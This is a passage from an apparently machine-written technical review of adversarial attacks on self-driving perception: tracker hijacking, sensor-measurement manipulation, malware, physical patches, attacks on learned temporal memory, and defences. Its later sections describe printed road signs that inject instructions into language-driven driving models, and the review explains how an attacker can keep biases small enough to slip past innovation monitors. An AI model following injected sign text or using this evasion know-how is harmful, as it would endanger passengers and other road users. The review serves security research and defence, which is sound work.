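The real difference is probably much larger. Because the average probability of injecting an error was 18%, about 82% of the runs labelled "permanent" contained no injected error. If those runs had the normal collision rate, about one in five of the remaining runs must have ended in a collision. A tracker would probably widen the gap, because it could remove many of the intermittent errors but not those that last for the whole run.

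The study's other safety measure, the average distance to the nearest vehicle, is less reliable. It was 8.6 metres in ordinary runs and 1.7 metres less in runs labelled "permanent". If only the 18% of runs with an active error caused this difference, their average would have to be 9.5 metres shorter, which is impossible when the ordinary average is 8.6 metres. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures are more plausible because they show no increase at the lowest error rates, but they all come from one intersection and one simple controller.

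### Failures on real roads

Perception errors have contributed to crashes without any attacker. In the fatal Tempe crash, the system repeatedly changed the pedestrian's label and discarded her tracking history. Jha and colleagues attribute a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot to delayed recognition. The vehicle ahead changed lanes and exposed another one, but Autopilot had begun to accelerate and recognised the second vehicle too late. Smoothing can't help with a vehicle that the system hasn't started tracking. One of the dangerous situations DriveFI found closely resembles the Autopilot crash.

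Nascimento and colleagues list more recent incidents, mostly from press reports. The most relevant to temporal smoothing is a series of recalls by the robotaxi company Zoox over intermittent tracking errors. They also mention Waymo cars that failed to detect chains and poles, Cruise cars that hit stationary or partly hidden pedestrians, and Teslas that braked for objects that weren't there. They present these incidents as context rather than technical evidence, and don't link any to an adversarial perturbation.

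Crash statistics are of limited help in finding such cases. The same researchers analysed about 6,300 reports that companies submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration between 2021 and 2025, covering automated driving and driver assistance. Among crashes in which the car was moving and someone reported an injury, 35% happened at intersections. The analysis sorts crashes by location rather than cause, and it doesn't adjust for miles driven. Even a detailed investigation could overlook an attack, because a sign hidden by an adversarial pattern may look the same in the car's records as one the detector missed without an attack.

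## Attacks that turn the tracker against itself

To hide an object that the car is already tracking, an attacker normally has to fool the detector for enough frames that the tracker deletes the object's track. Jia and colleagues found an attack that needs fewer frames, which they call tracker hijacking. A few displaced detections pull the track away from the object, and the tracker's own rules then maintain the error after the detector has recovered.

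### How a displaced box takes over a track

A hijacking pattern must erase the object's real box and, in the same frame, make the detector report a box of similar size slightly to one side. If the false box passes the gate, the tracker matches it with the object's track, and the filter adjusts its position and velocity estimates to fit it, as in the earlier example of a false sideways velocity. When the pattern stops working, the detector reports the real box again, but by then the track may be too far away to match it.

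The number of frames this takes depends on the gains. Suppose a tracker requires an overlap of at least 0.3. For a car 1.8 metres wide, this allows a sideways shift of 0.97 m, and the attacker places each false box that far to the left of the prediction. With the gains of the earlier example (0.2 for position and 0.5 per second for velocity) and 30 frames a second, the real box stops matching after five false ones. If engineers lower the measurement noise to 0.04 m², the gains rise to 0.5 and 1.25 per second, and two frames are enough. In both cases the track is by then about a metre off and moving left at 2.4 m/s.

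A tighter gate doesn't change these numbers. It reduces the largest shift the attacker can use, but it reduces the distance at which the real box stops matching by the same proportion. It only makes the final displacement and false velocity smaller.

For each frame of a video, Jia and colleagues' method finds the position farthest from the existing track that the tracker would still accept, then adjusts the patch until the detector outputs a box there. It stops once the real box no longer matches the track. Only the first frame needs a false box, because that box supplies the velocity. After that, erasing the real box is enough, and the track keeps moving on prediction alone.

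### The tests on recorded video

The researchers drew 100 random clips from the BDD100K driving videos and picked 20 that suited the attack. The goal was to make a parked car appear to move into the road in ten clips (a move-in attack) and to make the car ahead appear to leave the road in the other ten (a move-out attack). They changed pixels only within a small area they had marked on the back of each car. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, and could simulate the tracker.

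Hijacking took two to three frames on average. With three consecutive frames, it succeeded in nearly 100% of cases, whereas a pattern that only erased the box succeeded in at most about 25% unless it lasted for D frames. A single frame was enough in 50% of cases when the filter's measurement noise was set to 0.1, and in 30% when it was set to 0.01. This is surprising, because a lower noise setting raises the gain and should make hijacking easier, but the difference is only four of the 20 clips and may be chance.

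Move-in attacks needed fewer frames than move-out attacks. As the camera car drives past a parked car, the parked car moves away from the centre of the road relative to the camera. A false velocity towards the centre therefore differs more from the real motion than one away from it would, so the predicted box ends up farther from the real one.

An attack counted as successful if the real box no longer matched any track when the attack stopped. The tests included no planner or controller, so they measured the tracker's output but not how a car would respond. The clips were hand-picked, and even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true success rate of 86%.

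### How H and D change sides

A large D lets the tracker keep an object that the detector temporarily misses. After a hijacking, it also makes the tracker keep the false track for D frames without a single detection. The creation count, which normally filters out false objects, delays a new track for the real object until the detector has found it in H frames. The table shows the consequences for a false track moving sideways at 2.4 m/s, with a camera recording 30 frames a second and a car travelling at 35 mph.

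| Setting | False track survives | It drifts sideways by | Real object is missing for | The car travels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research rule (H = 6, D = 60) | 2 s | 4.8 m | 0.2 s | 3.1 m |
| Apollo, as listed (H = 4, D = 6) | 0.2 s | 0.5 m | 0.13 s | 2.1 m |
| Autoware.AI, as listed (H = 3, D = 5) | 0.17 s | 0.4 m | 0.1 s | 1.6 m |

With D = 60, which offered the best protection against erasure, the track of a parked car has time to cross the neighbouring lane, and the self-driving car may brake for it for up to two seconds. With D = 6, the same track disappears after moving half a metre. No single value of D is therefore best against both attacks.

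The effect of H is less serious. The intersection study by Nascimento and colleagues suggests that a gap of 0.2 seconds rarely causes a crash by itself. A move-out attack becomes dangerous mainly if the pattern keeps working and either interrupts the new track before the tracker confirms it or hijacks the new track too.

### Planning the whole sequence

Hijacking pushes each box as far as the gate allows. Other attacks plan a longer series of errors and take the filter's later response into account. Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, attacked a system that warns human drivers. Its Kalman filter combines camera and radar measurements of the vehicle ahead and estimates that vehicle's distance, speed and acceleration. The warning turns red if the vehicle is getting closer and its distance is no more than

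$$d^* = 1.2\,v + \frac{v^2}{0.8\,g}$$

where *v* is the closing speed and *g* is 9.8 m/s². The first term covers 1.2 seconds of reaction time and the second the braking distance at 0.4 *g*.

The attacker knows the filter's settings and can change the camera's measurements of distance and speed, but not the radar's. At every step, the attacker predicts the coming measurements and calculates the smallest changes that would produce the desired warning at the chosen time. The attacker applies only the first change, then repeats the calculation with the next real measurement. Engineers call this approach model predictive control and normally use it to steer machines.

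In one test, a car travelling at 60 mph approached a vehicle travelling at 38 mph. Without the attack, a red warning prompted the driver to start braking 14.6 m behind the vehicle, and the car needed only 12.8 m to avoid a crash. The attack suppressed the warning for half a second, which left the driver 9.6 m, and the car hit the vehicle at about 5 m/s (11 mph). The researchers calculated the collision from measurements recorded in the simulator CARLA and an assumed reaction time, so the test was not closed-loop.

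When the attacker could change measurements only during the half second itself, one of the ten red warnings still appeared, but with 1.25 seconds of preparation none did. In a second test, meant to cause a false alarm, the attack raised the measured speed of the vehicle ahead for nine steps and then cut it sharply, which the filter registered as hard braking.

The driver would notice little beforehand, but the changes to the measurements were large. To suppress all ten warnings, the attacker had to be able to change a measurement by 18 metres or 18 metres per second. With a limit of 16, the attacker suppressed only four warnings, and with a limit of 14, none. Such large changes are plausible for a filter that gives both sensors equal weight. To make a vehicle that is closing at 10 m/s seem to keep its distance, the camera's speed measurement has to be wrong by about 20 m/s, because the radar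 halves the effect. A simple comparison of the two sensors would reveal such an error.

*Stochastic MPC Based Attacks on Object Tracking in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sinha and Farhood, 2023) also describes an attack that keeps the innovations small. The attacker knows the filter's noise settings but can't read the victim's sensors, so it measures the vehicle ahead with its own. It must still be able to alter the victim's measurements, and the paper deliberately doesn't specify how.

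In one simulation, a car with adaptive cruise control drove at 67 mph towards a slower vehicle travelling at 56 mph. The attack changed the measurements from both sensors by at most 9 m and 4.5 m/s, and made the car collide with the slower vehicle. Allowing larger changes did not always help the attacker. When the limit was 15 m and the attack put little weight on keeping innovations small, the tracker stopped matching the false measurements to the track and deleted it. The gate therefore did constrain the attacker, even though it was 10 m wide.

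When the attacker could alter only the camera, the car came about a third closer than its safe distance but did not crash. Raising the limit from 6 to 15 hardly changed this, probably because the attack still had to avoid large innovations. The experiments used a simple simulation with two vehicles and no attack detector, so they don't show whether the small innovations would have kept the attack hidden.

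### RoboTack: small shifts at the right moment

*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes RoboTack, malware that combines small errors with careful timing. It needs the driving system's source code and access to its live camera feed, for instance through a device on an unencrypted camera cable. RoboTack alters pixels so that the detector's box for one object moves sideways, keeping each shift within one standard deviation of the detector's normal error.

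RoboTack uses the same safety margin δ as DriveFI, an earlier system from the same lead researcher. A small neural network predicts how far δ would fall if an attack began now and lasted a given number of frames. RoboTack attacks only if the predicted margin is small enough. It takes 4 to 20 frames to move the track and then maintains the false path, so the whole attack lasts roughly 10 to 65 frames.

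The team tested RoboTack in a simulator on Apollo 5.0 with two cameras and LiDAR. They counted a run as an accident if δ fell below 4 metres, because the simulator stopped at closer distances. The figures may therefore include near misses.

| Object and false impression | Frames altered (median) | Emergency braking | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead disappears | 48 | 53.5% | 31.7% |
| Car ahead leaves the lane | 65 | 37.3% | 17.3% |
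| Crossing pedestrian disappears | 14 | 94.4% | 82.6% |
| Crossing pedestrian leaves the lane | 32 | 97.8% | 84.1% |
| Parked car moves into the lane | 48 | 94.6% | – |
| Pedestrian at the roadside moves into the lane | 24 | 78.5% | – |

Across the first four scenarios, 52.6% of runs ended in an accident. When the same shifts started at random times and lasted for random durations, the figure was 5.1%. Timing therefore mattered at least as much as the ability to move a track, which agrees with the DriveFI results.

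The table also shows that attacks on cars caused accidents in 22% of runs, compared with 83% for attacks on pedestrians. Jha, Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to Apollo's LiDAR, which detected vehicles at distances where it did not yet detect pedestrians. For a distant pedestrian, there was therefore no LiDAR detection to contradict the camera. At 15 frames a second, hiding a pedestrian took about 0.9 seconds of altered images, while hiding a car took 3.2 seconds.

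### Physical versions

RoboTack and the two planned attacks require access to the car's data, whereas a pattern in the street has to produce the right displacement through the camera. An early physical attack of this kind, AttrackZone (2022), projected light onto the scene. According to *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), AttrackZone targets trackers that follow one chosen object by its appearance, and it requires full knowledge of the tracker's network. Self-driving cars have to follow many objects and usually do so by matching detections, so *ControlLoc* describes AttrackZone's effect on a car as uncertain.

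The ControlLoc attack applies hijacking to ordinary detection-based trackers with a patch on the back of a vehicle. It first searches for where on the vehicle a patch has the most influence. It then optimises the patch over many simulated views so that the vehicle's real bounding box disappears and a similar one appears to the side. The attacker needs complete knowledge of the detector but no access to the tracker, because most trackers of this type work alike.

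On recorded images, ControlLoc succeeded in 98.1% of cases on average across combinations of four detectors and four trackers. Ma, Wang and colleagues report that this was four times the rate of Jia and colleagues' method, which implies only about 25% for the older attack. Jia's team had measured nearly 100% on its own 20 clips, but that result did not carry over to other detectors and videos. Ma and Wang's team attributes the drop to the way the older method optimises its two goals, erasing one box and creating another.

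With a patch on a real car, the attack had an average success rate of 77.5% across different backgrounds, light conditions and directions of attack. Without the patch, the perception system worked normally in every case. In a separate simulation with Apollo, the attack caused a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop in 81.3% of runs on average. The physical tests measured the effect on tracking but did not include a self-driving car reacting to the patch, so the effect on driving was measured only in simulation.

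### Swapped identities and overloaded trackers

An attacker can also exploit the matching step without steering a track in a particular direction. *F&F Attack* (2023) erases real boxes and adds false ones around them, and one or two altered frames can be enough to make tracks switch identities. An object that takes over another's track also takes over its velocity. If a waiting pedestrian received the track of a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s, the tracker would move her predicted position by 2.5 metres after half a second without a detection. The attack changes pixels in recorded videos, mostly of pedestrians, so its effect on a car is unknown.

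*SlowTrack* (2023) adds so many false objects to the image that detection and tracking take much longer. The deletion count D makes this easier, because a false track still takes up computing time after its detections have stopped. Suppose an attack keeps 60 false boxes in each frame and moves each one after six frames. With H = 6, it creates an average of ten false tracks per frame. About 60 abandoned tracks then exist at any moment if D = 6, and about 600 if D = 60. The standard matching algorithm's running time can grow with the cube of the number of tracks.

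If the result arrives a second late, a car at 35 mph travels 15.6 metres on old information. In *SlowTrack*'s simulator tests with Apollo, the car usually crashed, but the researchers altered the images digitally and knew the detector. The paper therefore gives a strong reason to limit the number of tracks or the time spent on them, but weaker evidence that a printed pattern could cause such a delay.

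### A still pattern that seems to move

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses the change in viewing angle as a self-driving car approaches another vehicle. A fixed pattern covering the vehicle's body displaces the detected box by a different amount from each viewpoint. The displacement grows from frame to frame, so the tracker estimates that the vehicle is gradually moving into the car's lane. Earlier designers of printed patterns had tried to make them work equally well from every angle.

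The method optimises the pattern over three consecutive frames. It rewards displacement in a chosen direction and equal steps between frames, and it penalises changes to the box's size, direction or confidence score, so the box still looks like that of an ordinary vehicle. The attacker must know the detector but doesn't need to know the tracker or planner, although the method uses a planner to find the most dangerous direction.

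They rendered the pattern onto vehicles in 220 scenes from nuScenes and passed the results to two combinations of tracker, predictor and planner. An attack succeeded if the planner braked at 3 m/s² or more within the three frames. For the two most common types of scene, they tested each pattern on scenes not used to design it. The displacement averaged 0.12 m in the first frame, 0.29 m in the second and 0.52 m in the third. The planner braked hard in 55.3% of cases with one combination and 62.2% with the other, and the best result was 66.7%.

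The paper's highest figure, 87.5%, is much weaker evidence. It refers to seven of eight scenes with a van, and the researchers had optimised the pattern on those same scenes.

Some of the braking may also have little to do with the illusion. When Ju and colleagues removed the part of the method that rewards displacement, the box moved only 0.12 m in the third frame, but the planner still braked hard in 15.8% and 23.3% of cases. They don't report how often it braked hard without any pattern. But removing the preference for scenes with a large change of angle lowered the success rates from 57.5% and 65.0% to 35.0% and 51.7%, which supports their explanation of the effect.

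nuScenes has labels for two frames a second, so the three frames probably span one second. The false sideways speed would then be only about 0.4 m/s, which no gate would reject. The main obstacle for an attacker is the detector. A pattern designed for one detector displaced the box by at most 0.13 m on another. The team has not painted a real vehicle, and because the scenes were recordings, the braking could not change what the camera saw next.

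### Why a bias within the normal noise is hard to detect

A monitor can detect a bias by adding up the innovations over several frames, because random errors largely cancel out while the bias accumulates. This works well against abrupt hijacking. In the example with the lower gains, each false box lies 0.97 m from the prediction, or 2.2 standard deviations of a normal innovation. The hijacking needs five false boxes, but two in a row are enough to push the sum past a limit of three of its own standard deviations. With the higher gains, the first false box would exceed the limit on its own, but the car would have to respond within a frame.

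A smaller bias adds much less to the monitor's sum. Suppose the detector's normal error has a standard deviation of 40 cm and a pattern shifts every box by 40 cm. With a position gain of 0.2, the innovations shrink as the filter follows the shift, as in the earlier example of a constant displacement. The shift never adds more than 1.35 standard deviations to the sum, however many frames the monitor includes. Ordinary noise exceeds that value in more than one in six checks.

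How far such a bound lets the track move depends on what it limits. If the false box must stay within 40 cm of the real one, the track settles 40 cm to the side, picking up a false velocity of about 0.7 m/s on the way. If the pattern then erases the box for two seconds and the tracker has D = 60, the track drifts another 1.4 m, for a total of 1.8 m.

If the attacker only has to keep the innovation small, there is no fixed limit on how far the false box can move from the real car. Each false box only has to be close to the filter's prediction, which the earlier false boxes have already shifted. An attacker could imitate a car that swerves at 5 m/s². As calculated earlier, the filter follows such a swerve with innovations of about 0.33 m, only three quarters of their normal standard deviation. After one second, the false box would be 2.5 m from the real car. Jha, Cui and colleagues describe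 their limit as a bound on both the shift of the box and the difference between detector and filter. An attacker who uses a printed patch has less freedom, because a detector rarely reports a box far from the pattern that causes it.

A more sensitive monitor that averages over 30 frames and raises an alarm at three standard deviations would still allow a false swerve of 3.7 m/s², or 1.8 m of displacement in the first second. It would also raise an alarm whenever a real car swerved harder than that. Even if it checked each track only once a second, a street with 20 tracked objects would produce a false alarm about every 19 seconds.

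### Distrusting unusual deviations

A filter can give suspicious measurements less weight instead of raising an alarm. *A Certifiable Security Patch for Object Tracking in Self-Driving Systems via Historical Deviation Modeling* (2022) proposes this for trackers like the one in Apollo, and tests it on Apollo's tracker. The defence compares each new difference between detection and prediction with earlier differences. If the new difference is unusual, the filter relies more on its prediction.

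In the earlier example, if the filter reduced both gains to a quarter whenever a false box arrived near the edge of the gate, the hijacking would take 13 frames instead of five. The filter would also follow a real swerve more slowly. The defence has little evidence of a bias within the normal noise, because no single difference is unusual. An attacker who increases the shift slowly may also change the history that the defence uses for comparison.

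### A second sensor

LiDAR or radar provides a measurement that the camera's error doesn't affect, which the innovations don't. Averaging the sensors is the weaker way to use this measurement. If both sensors are equally precise, a 40 cm camera error still moves the combined estimate by 20 cm, and Sinha and Farhood's camera-only attack shows that such a remaining error can reduce a car's safety margin.

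Comparing the sensors directly works better. Suppose the camera's position error has a variance of 0.16 m² and the LiDAR's has a variance of 0.02 m², close to that of the better detector in the RobMOT tests. After ten comparisons, which take one second at a typical LiDAR rate, a constant camera error of 40 cm produces an average difference of three standard deviations, and after two seconds more than four. Unlike the innovation, this difference doesn't shrink as the filter adapts, because it doesn't depend on the filter's prediction.

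One second may still be too long, since RoboTack needed about 0.9 seconds to hide a pedestrian. The system also can't compare the sensors until the LiDAR has detected her. A small misalignment between the two sensors would also look like an attack, so the system has to learn and subtract such offsets without also learning the attacker's bias. When the sensors disagree, the system can't tell from the comparison which one is wrong. An attacker may also be able to fool both, and Ju and colleagues cite earlier attacks on camera-LiDAR systems as a reason not to regard fusion as a complete defence.

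## Driving networks that learn their own memory

A Kalman filter stores a few numbers for each object, and engineers can calculate from its gain and gate how far one bad frame moves them. Many newer driving networks instead learn during training how to combine past and present frames. In tests, this learned memory made a single corrupted frame less harmful, but no setting limits the damage, and errors that continue over several frames can build up in the memory.

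### How a network carries information forward

Many camera-based detectors combine the images from all the car's cameras into a bird's-eye view, a grid of the car's surroundings seen from above. Each cell contains features, which are numbers that describe that patch of ground. To use information from earlier images, the network keeps an earlier grid, shifts and rotates it to match the car's new position, and merges it with the new images.

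Some networks merge a fixed number of past grids at once. Recurrent networks keep a single grid and update it with every frame, so it contains traces of all earlier frames. *OnlineBEV* (2025) compared the two designs and found that a fixed set needed 17 frames to perform as well as the recurrent grid. Useful information can therefore survive in a recurrent grid for a long time, and errors may too.

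Another design stores object queries instead of a grid. Each query is a list of features for one possible object, and the network passes the queries from frame to frame and updates them. A query resembles a track, but it mixes position, speed and class in the same features, so engineers can't smooth any one of them separately. According to *OnlineBEV*, query-based detectors such as StreamPETR need less computation than detectors that process a whole grid.

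Vision-language-action models take camera images and text as input and output a path for the car. They can process several recent frames together. Some also write a short explanation before they plan, for example that the car should slow down to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead.

### One corrupted frame in BEVFormer

BEVFormer, a detector from 2022, uses a recurrent grid. Suppose it has detected the car ahead in ten frames, and in the eleventh a perturbation makes that car look like empty road. BEVFormer aligns the old grid, which still contains the car. For each cell, it then calculates how much to take from the old grid and how much from the new images, which show no car. The merged grid may still produce a detection, perhaps with a lower score or in a slightly wrong place. This grid, including the error, becomes the memory for the twelfth frame.

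In mathematical terms, the new grid B<sub>t</sub> is a function of the previous grid and the current images I<sub>t</sub>. If the corrupted frame leaves a small error *e* in the grid, the error *n* frames later is approximately

$$B_t = F(B_{t-1}, I_t), \qquad e_{t+n} \approx J_{t+n}\cdots J_{t+2}\,J_{t+1}\,e_t$$

where each J describes how strongly the grid in that frame depends on the one before. If every step reduces the error to 80%, 11% of it remains after ten clean frames. If every step enlarges it by 5%, it is 63% larger by then.

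A Kalman filter that tracks only position, with a constant gain K, multiplies the error by 1 − K in each clean frame. Engineers know this factor before the car drives. In BEVFormer, the factor depends on the images, so it can vary from street to street, and an attacker may be able to influence it.

BEVFormer also has no gate. It can learn to give an unusual input little weight, but it calculates that weight from the corrupted features. Engineers can test how the network usually behaves, but they can't determine the worst case from its settings. If a network merges a fixed number of frames, a corrupted frame is guaranteed to have no influence once it drops out of the set.

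### Whether the memory dampens errors

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, attacked BEVFormer by changing pixels in recorded drives and measured how far the grid's features differed from those of an unattacked run. This error in the eleventh frame was 0.22 when they attacked every frame up to and including it, and 0.16 when they attacked only that frame, so a clean memory reduced the error by 27%.

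A position filter with a gain of 0.2 benefits much more from a clean history than BEVFormer did. One detection displaced by a metre moves the filter's estimate 0.2 m, while eleven in a row move it 0.91 m, so a clean history reduces the error by 78%. BEVFormer responded more like a filter with a gain of about 0.7, which mostly follows the newest frame. The comparison is rough because feature errors are not distances. The measurements end with the attacked frame, so they don't show how long the error would have lasted.

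Under the continuous attack, the error rose from 0.11 in the first frame to 0.27 in the third and then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28. The memory apparently carried errors forward, but they did not keep growing.

The team also compared networks with and without memory by their nuScenes Detection Score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with errors in properties such as position and speed. They attacked every frame for BEVFormer. For BEVDepth and BEVDet, whose versions with memory add one recent frame to the current one, they attacked only the current frame.

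| Network | Frames attacked | Score without attack (no memory → memory) | Score under attack (no memory → memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-Base | All | 0.413 → 0.518 | 0.159 → 0.145 |
| BEVFormer-Small | All | 0.262 → 0.479 | 0.132 → 0.159 |
| BEVDepth | Current only | 0.406 → 0.484 | 0.149 → 0.214 |
| BEVDet | Current only | 0.377 → 0.457 | 0.107 → 0.159 |

A clean past frame raised the score under attack by almost half, but both networks still scored less than half as well as they did without an attack. A conventional tracker after the detector would therefore still help bridge the attacked frame.

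The evidence that memory makes a sustained attack more harmful is weaker. Under sustained attack, memory made BEVFormer-Base perform slightly worse and BEVFormer-Small perform better. When the attack placed a patch on each object, which is closer to a printed pattern, memory lowered BEVFormer-Base's score by at most 0.009. Xie and colleagues applied all these attacks digitally and optimised them with full knowledge of the networks.

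Results are also mixed for errors not caused by an attacker. *RoboBEV* (2023) tested bird's-eye-view networks on images with simulated snow, darkness, lost frames and other faults. Using several frames made one network, BEVerse, considerably more robust. The researchers suspected that errors accumulate in another network, BEVFormer, because it constantly updates its stored features, whereas BEVerse uses a fixed set of frames.

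An extended version of the study, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), measured this in BEVFormer. With memory, the error grew over consecutive corrupted frames but stayed lower than without memory. The comparison is biased towards the network with memory, because that network also produced the clean features used as the reference.

A longer memory doesn't always help. When frames were lost, a version of the SOLOFusion network with only a short history kept 56% of its normal score, compared with 51% for a version with only a long history and 64% for one with both.

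Speed estimates are particularly sensitive to degraded input. In the extended study, the networks with memory estimated speed much better than those without, but even mild changes in lighting markedly increased their errors. *Exploring Recurrent Long-term Temporal Fusion for Multi-view 3D Perception* (2023) found that losing half of the frames raised a recurrent network's speed error by 55%. Giving the network the time between frames, which a Kalman filter already uses, reduced the error by 25%.

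### Camera attacks on complete driving networks

These experiments measured detections in recorded drives. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests in CARLA on Transfuser and Interfuser, two networks that plan the car's path directly from sensor data. They disturbed the camera images but not the LiDAR data. One attack imitated sound waves that shake a camera's stabiliser and blur the image, another imitated electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes, and a third added patterns that detectors mistake for objects.

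The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every violation. For example, each collision with another vehicle multiplies it by 0.6. The table shows the scores for blurred images.

| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| One in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| One in 4 | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

With one frame in 11 blurred, a 20-frame-a-second camera feed has fewer than two blurred frames a second, yet Transfuser had two collisions. The paper describes no memory of past camera frames in either network, so the networks probably had little to compensate for a blurred one. Averaging several frames might have helped against these brief errors, but the experiment didn't test this.

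The results for intermittent attacks are uncertain because the researchers tested each setting only once, on a single 1.1 km route. Under strong electromagnetic interference, Transfuser scored 100 when every fourth frame was attacked but only 21.6 when every eleventh was. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than in the normal run, where it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The drop under continuous blur is much more convincing, since both networks lost at least 98% of their normal score.

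Sahu and colleagues also built an attack detector. It compares the images from three overlapping cameras with one another and with the previous frame, and classifies the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks. It runs in 0.16 milliseconds. In testing, it correctly classified all 4,450 samples, which came from a different route than the training data.

However, the test used the same three attacks as the training, and the attacker didn't know about the detector. A printed pattern might be harder to detect, because it can look consistent across cameras and frames. Even zero false alarms on the 1,780 normal samples would not rule out a false alarm rate of 0.17%, or about one every 30 seconds at 20 frames a second. The researchers suggest that the car could switch to a safe backup controller after an alarm, but they have not tested this.

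### Typing errors in the text input

Vision-language-action models can also make mistakes when the camera images are correct. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models from NVIDIA, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, by corrupting only the text instruction. The corruptions changed capital letters, scrambled words or altered characters. Similar errors could come from faulty speech recognition.

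In 50 closed-loop simulations per model, the software chose a new random corruption each time it called the model. The attack changed the car's path in 72% of runs with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. An attack counted as successful if the car's average distance from the recorded route exceeded that of a normal run by a set amount over a sustained period. These figures therefore measure deviation from the route, not crashes, although successful attacks also often led to new safety violations.

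If the random corruptions had pushed the path equally often in each direction, their effects should have partly cancelled out. The deviations may have lasted because corrupted text tends to change the path in a consistent direction, or because the car didn't fully correct earlier deviations. Some of the deviations may also be due to chance, since simulated runs vary even without an attack, and subtracting the error of one normal run doesn't remove this variation.

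In tests on recordings, the written explanation was an unreliable warning sign. It often changed a lot when the path barely changed, and it sometimes stayed almost the same when the path changed a lot. A monitor that checked only the explanations would miss some of the dangerous cases.

A simple text filter converted the instruction to lower case, removed special characters and corrected words using a small vocabulary. In the tests on recordings, this reduced the success rate of attacks on the explanation as a whole from 84% to 43%. The filter works on each instruction separately, so it needs no memory. It does nothing against altered camera images, and the researchers note that it doesn't address attackers who adapt to it.

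### Influence over many control cycles

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called JackZebra that tries to redirect a self-driving car without causing a crash. The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead with a screen on the back of their vehicle. The screen shows one of five patterns, which the researchers optimised to make the following car go straight or steer left or right by 6 or 18 degrees. The attacker's software uses a rear-facing camera to track how the car responds and chooses the next pattern based on that response.

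This solves two problems that printed patterns have. The attacker keeps a roughly constant distance, so the pattern stays about the same size in the victim's camera. The attacker can also correct failures by changing the pattern again. In tests with two driving models, the steering changed in the intended direction after only 73% of pattern changes for SimLingo and 78% for TCP. If the victim drifted back towards its own route, the software could switch to a pattern with a stronger effect. These corrections keep the errors in one direction, so a filter in the victim would not average them out.

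In CARLA, the victim reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes with each model. Across the models, the attack succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one intersection but only 20 of 26 with three, because the victim kept trying to return to its planned route. A defence that smooths suspicious areas of the image reduced successes with TCP from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14 on the shortest routes. In four of the five failures, the victim still completed at least 98% of the attacker's route.

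The success rates may include runs in which the victim would have followed the vehicle ahead without an attack. The researchers report no simulated runs with a blank screen on the lead vehicle, which would show how often this happens. Their physical test, which used a small indoor robot car and a phone as the attacker's screen, does show that the patterns themselves affect steering. In one room, the car steered an average of 20.5 degrees to the left with the "left" pattern and 13.1 degrees to the right with the "right" pattern, compared with 1.4 degrees to the right without a pattern. The robot was programmed to go straight, so this test doesn't show whether the patterns can override a planned turn.

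Both sets of tests show that an attacker can maintain a bias through many cycles of perception and control. A recurrent memory could carry this kind of error forward, but neither set measured how a learned memory affects the attack.

### Signs that give instructions

A model that processes language may also follow written instructions that appear on the road. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed deceptive written instructions in the scene and tested them on four systems, including the driving model DriveLM and a real robot vehicle. The method first searches for effective words and then adjusts the sign's colour, font size and position, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*. The attack succeeded in 81.8% of tests with DriveLM and in more than 87% with the robot vehicle, under different lighting and from different angles.

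Smoothing doesn't help here, because the model reads the sign correctly. A sign that reads "PROCEED ONWARD" shows the same words in every frame, whereas an adversarial pattern may fail at some distances. A vote over 60 frames would be unanimous, and a memory for signs might preserve the instruction after the sign is out of view.

Distance offers only limited protection. With the camera from the GhostStripe tests, letters 15 cm tall would cover about 15 lines of the image at 40 metres, which is probably enough to read them. At 35 mph, the car would take 2.6 seconds to reach the sign from there.

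The error occurs when the model decides what to do. In the robot test, the model recognised the obstacle and the risk of a collision but still concluded that it was safe to continue. The researchers propose filters that check text in images before the model responds to it, training that makes models less likely to treat such text as instructions, and a way to authenticate commands. A car could also accept instructions only from recognised types of traffic sign, but it would then need another way to understand temporary roadworks signs.

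Other models may be less vulnerable. Teymoorianfard and colleagues also gave the Alpamayo models malicious instructions without typing errors, and both models largely ignored them. But the researchers gave these instructions as text input, so the result doesn't show how the models would respond to a sign in the camera image.

### Safety checks outside the network

All these results come from research software, simulations and small robots, not commercial robotaxis. The Alpamayo tests are the closest to industry because NVIDIA developed the models, but the simulator applied each planned path directly, so the tests measured the models alone, without a separate tracker or other safeguards that a car might add.

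Interfuser has the only rule-based driving safeguard in these experiments, a safety controller that can restrict the planned steering, throttle and brake commands. Sahu and colleagues credit the controller with Interfuser's better results under attack, but the two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Under continuous blur, Interfuser completed only 9% of the route and spent 45% of its drive outside its lane. The controller relies on a map of nearby objects that the same network produces, so it can't brake for a vehicle the network has missed.

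Steering limits like openpilot's restrict only how quickly the car turns. An independent tracker would need its own detector and preferably a different sensor, such as LiDAR. It could then apply a known gain and gate to each object, and the car could brake whenever its planned path crossed a confirmed track. This should stop a car that follows a written instruction towards an obstacle. It would not stop the JackZebra attack, because the redirected car stays on clear roads. The car would have to compare its actual route with the planned one, using satellite positioning and a map, to detect that attack.
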